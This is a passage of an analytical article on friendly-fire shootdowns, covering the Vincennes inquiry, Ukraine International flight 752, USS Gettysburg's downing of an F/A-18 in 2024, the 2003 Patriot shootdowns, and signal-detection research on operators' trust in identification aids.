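The two senior commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistaken reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single fact would have settled the matter. The first correct altitude that failed to reach Rogers came only 20 seconds before the order to fire. The crew had designated the contact "unidentified assumed hostile" before the F-14 announcement, and Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way without that announcement, because it had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated radio warnings.

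Crowe's argument depends on treating an unknown aircraft as an enemy by default, in which case removing the wrong label changes little. Without that default, the Mode 3 reply, the climb and the position inside a commercial air corridor were all evidence of an airliner, though none was conclusive, since an attacker can also send a Mode 3 code and fly in a corridor. Rogers did give some weight to missing evidence. When his air-defence officer urged him to fire at 20 miles, he held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He had less than a minute to make the final decision, while also directing a gun battle. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, David Carlson, the captain of Sides, was looking at the same track and thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

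The errors persisted in the first public account, in which Crowe described the aircraft as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. Crowe later wrote that Iran bore the main responsibility, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, arguing that the ship had destroyed the aircraft in Iranian airspace.

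Crist had issued the air-defence officer a letter of censure for failing to check the reports, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. That would have shown the ship's correct data to the person deciding, but would not have addressed the stray Mode 2 reply.

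### Ukraine International flight 752

The Vincennes crew had an accurate track but attached the wrong identity to it. According to the Iranian government, the track itself was in the wrong place in the worst shootdown by Iran's own forces.

Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. A Revolutionary Guards unit operating a Tor, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar, fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 within about half a minute, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the aircraft down, then admitted it.

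According to the final report that Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published in March 2021, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it with north, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was to the south-east, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but appeared on the operator's screen to the west-south-west, at 250 degrees. It had just left the airport, but the error made it look like something flying in from the south-west. The operator tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the approval that procedures required.

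Turning the whole picture around the launcher would have left the target's distance, height and speed correct, and the target would still have been shown coming closer. Only its direction would have been wrong, so an aircraft 10 kilometres away would have appeared about 16 kilometres from its real position. This kind of registration fault can split one aircraft into two tracks, but a launcher working alone has no second track to compare with the first. Checking against any other correctly aligned radar would have exposed the 107-degree error immediately.

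Critics doubted that the misalignment could fully explain the shootdown. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found the sequence plausible but thought the report offered little evidence for it. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, dismissed the report as an attempt to hide the true causes. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, argued that proper procedures would have prevented the shootdown even with a misaligned unit. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned it, but blamed Iranian officials for recklessness and incompetence.

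Much of this criticism is about access. Iran's civil investigators depended on the armed forces for their account of what happened at the launcher, and outsiders could not examine the unit or freely question its crew. The account itself is also open to question, because other airliners left the same airport that morning. If the launcher's radar was operating when they did, each of them should also have appeared in the wrong part of the sky. A gross alignment error would explain why a departing airliner looked like an intruder, but not why Iran left its airspace open to airliners that night or why the operator fired alone.

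### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Carrier jets had struck the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had fired back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18F Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Gettysburg then fired at two American F/A-18F fighters that were returning to land on the carrier.

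The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The most detailed account of its contents is TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A friendly jet could appear on the cruiser's screens as friendly by two main automatic routes, and both had a record of trouble:

- IFF replies: crew members described intermittent failures in which old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, or replies did not join the tracks from CEC. CEC (Cooperative Engagement Capability) is a network that pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. A reply that fails to join a track leaves the track without an identity, even if the jet's transponder is working perfectly.
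- Position reports: aircraft on Link 16 broadcast who and where they are. The cruiser had lost the link repeatedly, and Air Force Times reported that it was down that evening from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Zulu (Greenwich time). The shots came at 11:25 and 11:26, more than two hours after it returned. Investigators still listed a fault with Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies, so the link may have been up without placing every friendly symbol where it belonged.

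Other things went wrong at about the same time. A helicopter landing on the cruiser forced the crew to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead had a faulty radar. The watch in the combat information centre was changing over as the jets came home, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The new watch did not know that the IFF system had malfunctioned, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some on board thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

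#### What the missing fault report changed

How to read "unknown" depends heavily on whether the crew knew about the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles are in the air, and that IFF and Link 16 each independently fail to label 5 percent of friends. Only one friend in 400 lacks both labels, so on average there are 0.05 unlabelled friends and two missiles, and an unlabelled track is friendly about 2 percent of the time. If faults raise each failure rate to 30 percent, 9 percent of friends, or 1.8 aircraft, lack both labels, and an unlabelled track is friendly about 47 percent of the time. The symbol on the screen is the same in both cases, so only a crew that knows about the faults can tell them apart.

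This calculation ignores everything else the crew could have used, such as speed, height and the plan for the jets' return. The report mentions "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators concluded that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also found that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

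The crew of the first jet, which was configured as a tanker, saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, but it then turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. The pilot of the second jet lit the afterburners and kept a hand near the ejection handle while the next missile's motor burned out. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg's crew also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

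A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff was one of the first to notice the mistake, seeing "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, at 11:25 on what the cruiser had called a cruise missile. So at least one display in the group showed the right identity by then. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. The two shots came within about a minute of each other, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the shot at the second jet, but the investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped it.

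#### Equipment or crew

The investigators put most of the blame on Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him in January 2025. But they also cited the faulty IFF, Link 16 and shared-track equipment and the crew's poor proficiency. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, challenge from the crew and cohesion in the group, and its summary omits the equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failure contributed, which may be true of the jets but not of the cruiser, whose IFF malfunction the same article reports.

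Gettysburg's crew had trained too little with the carrier group. The ship had operated with the group on seven of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea only three or four days before. A planned ten-day group exercise was cut to two days because the Navy was short of a refuelling ship. The cruiser ran the group's air defence, but its crew had no part in planning the strike and did not understand when the jets would return. A better-prepared crew might have questioned the label "unknown" even without knowing the reason for it.

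Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on an unofficial blog, claims that a sailor on Gettysburg recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that the report got stuck in the ship's computers. The post also describes CEC as down altogether, whereas the quoted findings describe IFF replies that intermittently failed to join its tracks. If the claim about the button is right, a correct identification existed on board but never reached the track the captain was using to make his decision. The claim deserves caution because the blacked-out passages make it impossible to check.

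#### The repairs

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted that Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defences. The ship still had an IFF interoperability problem, which a Navy officer told reporters existed "across the board", so other crews could have been looking at friendly jets marked unknown for the same reason.

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system and had started 15 training initiatives. The work was not complete, as the officer described a software fix under way and a fleet "on a path" to clearing the backlog. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander responsible for the Red Sea at the time of the shootdown, wrote when he signed off the investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk the carrier group had built up. His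 remark is consistent with the weeks before the shootdown, when IFF and Link 16 kept failing and, as TWZ reported, word of the failures was not properly passed up the chain of command.

*War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Navy was sending software corrections to deployed ships faster than before. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who manages the Navy's combat systems, attributed the speed to automated testing and virtual copies of the systems. His main example was defence against drones. The Navy has not published test results showing whether IFF replies are now attached to the right tracks.

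## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer wrongly labelled the aircraft, whereas USS Gettysburg's crew had fired at tracks that their equipment left unidentified. Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's transmissions. In eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

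### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, several launchers and a control van in which two people run the air battle. The radar steers its beam electronically and does work for which older systems needed nine radars. A battalion control centre supervises several batteries and connects them to the rest of the force. An object passes through these steps:

1. Track: the computer builds a track from the radar's detections.
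2. Classify: the computer compares the track's flight profile (its speed, height and path) with rules that engineers have written for aircraft, anti-radiation missiles and ballistic missiles.
3. Question: the battery's interrogator sends an IFF question, and the computer records any reply.
4. Display: a symbol for the object's class appears on the operators' screens.
5. Engage: in semi-automatic mode, the computer waits for an operator to authorise a launch. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it.
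6. Intercept: the missile flies to its target, and an operator can still abort it on the way.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ greatly, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, regards the semi-automatic mode as only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot. In automatic mode, operators can do little to influence a launch beyond stopping it or keeping the launcher on standby, which prevents it from firing.

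| Mode | Launchers | What happens when a track qualifies as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The computer waits for an operator's authorisation |
| Automatic | Standby | No launcher can fire |
| Automatic | Ready | The first available launcher fires unless an operator stops it |

Different objects can satisfy the same classification rule. An anti-radiation missile descends towards the radar it is homing on, and a jet descending towards an airfield in the same direction can follow a similar path for a while.

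The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry into the first shootdown, lists the lack of an IFF reply among the characteristics by which Patriot identified a hostile missile. A missing reply could therefore count twice, first by helping to produce the missile symbol and again when an operator took it as confirmation of that symbol.

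### RAF Tornado ZG710

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, still 22 March in London, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, in the second of two Tornados. They had completed their checks, including the IFF switches, and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards the battery. There was no reply to an IFF interrogation of the track. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly.

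The RAF Board found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, but that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The classification rules were also too broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, although the battery faced only Iraq's.

The real limits are not public, so invented numbers illustrate the effect here. Suppose the rule accepts any object descending towards the radar at between 200 and 1,300 metres a second. A jet approaching its base at 230 metres a second qualifies. If every anti-radiation missile Iraq was known to own flew faster than 600 metres a second, raising the lower limit to 600 would exclude the jet and still catch those missiles. The narrower rule would miss a slower missile that Iraq had acquired secretly, so it depends on good intelligence.

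The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The RAF Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friend with a broken transponder. The makeshift link may also explain why the crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using.

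The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The RAF Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Unlike a missile homing on a radar, a jet heading for a runway has to turn or level off.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds instead. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in a minute but only 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves much less of its path to recognise it by. The RAF Board's estimate is probably the better one, because the Board examined this one case using the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions the figure in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles. The two figures may also measure different intervals, such as the time the symbol was on the screen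 and the time left once the computer recommended firing.

The Tornado's route was another factor. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which came out before any official findings, repeated a report that the aircraft had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait. The RAF Board found that it had followed the published speeds and heights. Those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the areas their missiles covered.

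### Why the Tornado did not reply

British and American investigators agreed that the Tornado gave no IFF reply, but disagreed about how much of the accident this explained. On 14 May 2004 Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the war, announced that a failure in the aircraft's transponder had caused the misidentification. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew. On the same day the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the Tornado while following its own rules. He listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors, along with the broad classification criteria and the rules of engagement.

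The RAF Board's evidence for a transponder fault was indirect. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and it had worked. A British anti-aircraft missile unit that regularly questioned departing aircraft had logged no problem, though it may not have questioned the Tornado. There was no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF question during its mission. The RAF Board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the set off. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, because some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew knew a procedure for returning with a broken IFF set but had no reason to use it.

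The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout the engagement, which also suggests that the fault was in the aircraft. However, the RAF Board's two findings about IFF are hard to reconcile. It held that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely, but a transponder without power would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either. Loading the codes could have saved the Tornado only if the fault was confined to Mode 4.

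The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war, treated the failure as part of a wider problem. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board's task force was "puzzled" that nobody had provided the resources for a lasting fix. ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all the American services, traces its origin to a November 2001 directive that included guidance to strengthen Mode 4 procedures. It was approved in December 2002, three months before the invasion.

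A widespread weakness in Mode 4 makes a hidden fault on one Tornado less surprising, and also a weaker explanation for the accident. Batteries that met thousands of friendly aircraft were bound to meet some with broken transponders. The RAF Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but a narrower classification rule might also have prevented it, and a short delay probably would have.

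### The F-16 near Najaf

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and injured nobody, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Accounts differ on how close the battery was to firing. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch, which would mean the pilot narrowly avoided being shot down. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds an unconfirmed claim that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If that is true, nobody was in the van to stop a launch. The Defense Science Board wrote only that the aircraft had fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".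 A radar can lock on to an aircraft without the crew intending to fire, so the clearest misidentification in this incident is the pilot's.

The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that "more than a few" aircrews had to drop chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvre hard and call the AWACS radar aircraft to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, reported evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. Patriot systems therefore probably misclassified more friendly aircraft during the war than the two they shot down, though a lock alone does not prove that the computer had mislabelled the aircraft.

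The F-16 incident also helps in judging whether the battery had to fire at the Tornado so quickly, because an anti-radiation missile did hit a Patriot battery and the Army's loss was a damaged radar. One case isn't enough to tell how dangerous such hits usually are, and a battery without its radar can't protect anyone from ballistic missiles. But with friendly jets constantly overhead and little sign of Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, waiting was probably the safer choice.

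### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but moved the launchers to standby. Hawley attributes the second shootdown to this arrangement.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18s on their way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Central Command released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it gave this sequence:

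1. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion control centre.
2. The centre designated the jet's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the jet and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was aimed at them and the unit they were defending.
4. Each report made the others more confident.
5. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White died.

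Hawley's version in *Patriot Wars* differs on two important points. He writes that electromagnetic interference with the radar had caused the computer to create a ballistic missile track where there was no missile. The battalion's tactical director then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher became ready, the system fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but the F/A-18 was nearby, and the interceptor hit it.

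According to Central Command, soldiers misread an aircraft and chose to fire. Hawley says they were looking at a false track and nobody intended to fire at that moment. His account explains how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which the official summary left open. The false track had the path of a ballistic missile, so the jet itself need not have flown like one. But he published this account 14 years after the event, and in his 2007 paper he had written, as the Defense Science Board did, that the F/A-18 itself was misclassified. Interference could have produced matching tracks at two batteries if it affected both radars, but that is a guess.

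The two accounts of the order may be easier to reconcile. Given the state of the system, an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire, and investigators summarising events may have described it by its effect. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures, but gives no details.

The agreement between two batteries deserved less weight than it received, because batteries running the same kind of software and watching the same airspace could easily share a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 100 to 1 against a new track being a missile, and that a "missile" label is 50 times as likely for a real missile as for anything else. One battery's label raises the chance of a missile to 33 percent. A second label raises it to 96 percent if the two batteries make mistakes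 independently. If the same interference or software rule misled both, the chance stays at 33 percent.

Central Command's spokeswoman said nobody was punished. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### How the investigations compare

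| | What it emphasised | The Tornado's missing reply | The crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Board of Inquiry (Ministry of Defence) | Eight contributory factors, from classification rules to aircraft routes | A fault, probably in the power supply, and one factor among the eight | Fully trained and within the rules, but drilled on generic threats |
| Central Command | The transponder for the Tornado, and mutually reinforcing errors for the F/A-18 | The failure that resulted in misidentification | No negligence in the Tornado case, broken launch procedures in the F/A-18 case |
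| Defense Science Board | Poor Mode 4, isolated batteries and largely automatic operation | Part of a wider Mode 4 problem | Trained to trust the software |
| Army Research Laboratory (Hawley) | Automation that left operators with a role nobody had prepared them for | Not central to the explanation | Followed their training |

In an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, McCarthy lists three conditions that had to coincide: a friendly aircraft was within range of a missile system, it went unrecognised, and the system engaged it. Central Command's explanation covers only the failure of recognition. The RAF Board's eight factors cover all three conditions, including the route that took the aircraft past the battery and the rules that let the crew fire. The Board's analysis is therefore more useful for prevention, though the brief American announcement may leave out findings from the investigation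 behind it.

The British and American investigators shared evidence, so their agreement is not completely independent either. The RAF Board had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from witnesses of both nationalities, and credited the US Army's cooperation for much of the detail in its report. The Board's findings on the aircraft are the strongest public evidence about the Tornado. There is much less public evidence about the F/A-18 because the full reports by the Army and the Defense Science Board are classified.

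### Two aircraft and nine missiles

Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Army counted all nine engagements as successes in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The Defense Science Board counted eight as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused casualties or damage.

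The Board also noted that this test was limited, because the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight, unlike the Scud missiles Iraq had fired in 1991. But their ranges were short, and Patriot crews had to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening missiles engaged | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Engagements by US batteries that hit friends | 2 of 11 | 18% |
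| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 of 41,000 | about 1 in 20,500 |

The 18 percent figure alarmed Army leaders, but like friendly fire's share of combat deaths in 1991, it is high partly because the enemy did so little. With 98 successful engagements instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up 2 percent of engagements. The sortie figure of one in 20,500 understates the risk to aircraft that flew within range of a Patriot battery, because many of the 41,000 flights never came near one.

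Even a very small chance of error could have produced the shootdowns. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had observed all 41,000 flights, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. That is an upper limit, since the batteries were spread across eight countries. Two errors in 2.5 million encounters is a rate of less than one in a million. With that many encounters, reducing the expected number of shootdowns to 0.1 would have required an error rate of about one in 25 million. The Defense Science Board used the same reasoning to argue for protection that didn't depend on IFF, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

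### Teaching crews to trust the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the shootdowns. He described the operators' working life as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and observed training. In a 2007 paper, Hawley traced the problem back through decades of decisions.

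Patriot's engineers had taken the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft from both sides, where misclassification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

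In 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to manage every part of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley thinks the Army's satisfaction with Patriot then led to complacency. The Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and warnings about the misclassifications did not reach the people training the crews. Testers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes but never checked whether they could. Hawley describes a culture in which crews learned the opposite: "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of what the Army's board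 of inquiry called "rote drills", and the board judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, quotes a Patriot platoon leader who found the air battles in training unrealistic because so much happened at once. "All it trains you to do is just react," the officer said. A trainee who faces a screen full of enemy missiles learns that hesitation is the main danger. That lesson was often wrong in Iraq, where there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

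Hawley calls the result misuse, meaning unwarranted reliance on an automated aid. There is good evidence that training was poor, since the RAF Board, the Army's board and the Defense Science Board all criticised it. It is harder to show that better-trained crews would have held fire. The research team did not compare crews with different training, and Hawley had a stake in the explanation, having warned about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. Vane's request also included a diagnosis, since he asked how to maintain vigilance and spoke of the operators' "absolute trust in automation".

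The Patriot crew's trust in their display explains the known facts of the Tornado shootdown better than inattention does. They noticed the symbol, and the track was questioned before they fired. They appear to have been alert to what was on their screen, but had little reason or means to doubt it.

### The case for automation

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require an automatic protocol. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine missiles in 30 days, an average of one every 80 hours. Suppose instead that 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one. The operator can judge six in that time, and the other 14 get through unless the computer acts by itself. Hawley, despite his criticisms, agrees that operators who distrust the system or insist on controlling each step would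 be overwhelmed in such an attack.

One compromise would be to let the computer fire automatically only at ballistic missiles and require an operator's approval for everything else. This might have helped with the Tornado, if the operator had the time and information to doubt the label. But the rule depends on the computer classifying targets correctly, so it would not have helped with the F/A-18, whose track was labelled as a ballistic missile while the system was in its ballistic missile mode.

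Adding operators also does little if they all see the same wrong label. According to Central Command, people at two batteries and a control centre considered the F/A-18 track and together became more confident. A second person helps most when they have a separate source of information, such as the flight schedule or another unit's radar. The Defense Science Board found that the links for sharing such information were "simply not there". A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

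Hawley describes systems like Patriot as being in a dangerous middle ground. The computer is not reliable enough to work alone, but when it works alone most of the time, its supervisors lose the practice and overview they need to correct it. If they are poorly trained, the system is in effect fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

Too much caution also created a risk in 2003. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each engagement, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. The batteries fired no more missiles during the war, and according to Hawley it was lucky that no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came towards them.

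### What changed afterwards

The RAF's recommendations dealt mainly with the Tornado and its flight. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to respond to every kind of IFF failure. With either change, the crew would have learned of a fault in time to use the procedure for returning without IFF. The ministry said in May 2004 that the recommendations were being carried out.

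The US Army announced in December 2004 that it had added satellite radios at battalion control centres to carry voice and data from higher headquarters. It said it had also improved the software that classified and matched tracks. It later tested a larger software upgrade, along with a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters that might take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. The larger team, with a better picture of the airspace, was meant to make more accurate decisions, if it could make them fast enough.

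In his 2007 paper, Hawley reported that mistaken attacks on friends, and the faults that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent" in the upgrade's operational test. During preparations in 2005 and 2006, his team had noticed that the soldiers were not meeting their training goals, so the test could not cleanly separate weaknesses in the software from weaknesses in the crew, although a real battery would suffer from both. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the existing training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the upgrade nevertheless gave these problems little attention.

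Ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, he reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and begun using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people out of air battle jobs before they became experts. The same kinds of mistakes as in 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

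The number of later shootdowns would be a poor measure of these repairs, because the Air Force still had to approve Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017. A battery that cannot fire without permission may avoid hitting friendly aircraft even if its computer mislabels them as often as before. Tests that record every misclassification, including those that never lead to a launch, would give better evidence. Patriot could not fully use Mode 5's final interrogation before firing in the June 2013 test. That check might have protected the F/A-18 if the launch was a deliberate response to a misidentified aircraft, but probably not if the interceptor was following a false track.

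## Experiments on people who use identification aids

Hawley blamed the Patriot shootdowns partly on crews who trusted the software too much, but nobody could rerun those engagements with a different crew or display. In a laboratory, psychologists can show people simulated targets, give some participants an aid that labels the targets, and vary how often the aid is wrong. They know what every target is, so they can compare the mistakes people make with and without the aid.

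### Hits, false alarms and readiness to fire

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. In a shooting task, firing at an enemy is a hit and firing at a friend is a false alarm. In the model, each target gives the shooter an impression of hostility. The strength of the impression follows a bell curve, which is centred higher for enemies than for friends. The shooter fires when the impression is stronger than some threshold.

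Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the shooter is cautious, and a negative one that he is quick to fire. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *A*:

- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)
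- *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1.

| Invented shooter | Enemies fired at | Friends fired at | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Quick to fire | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
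| Neutral, with a better sight | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

The first three shooters can tell friend from enemy equally well and differ only in their readiness to fire. The fourth makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the neutral shooter because he has better evidence.

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each mistake is. In the earlier case, shooting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, and friends and enemies are equally common. A shooter with a sensitivity of 2 should then fire only when his impression is at least nine times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, so his bias should be ln(9) / 2, or about 1.1. He would fire at 2 percent of friends and only 46 percent of enemies.

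Expectations can also move the threshold. In an experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 figures, one at a time. Before some sets of encounters, they read a warning of a general threat in the area. The warning did not significantly improve their hit rate, but it slightly increased how often they mistook a friend or neutral for an enemy. That increase was marginal, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the F-15 pilots' mistake over Iraq in 1994.

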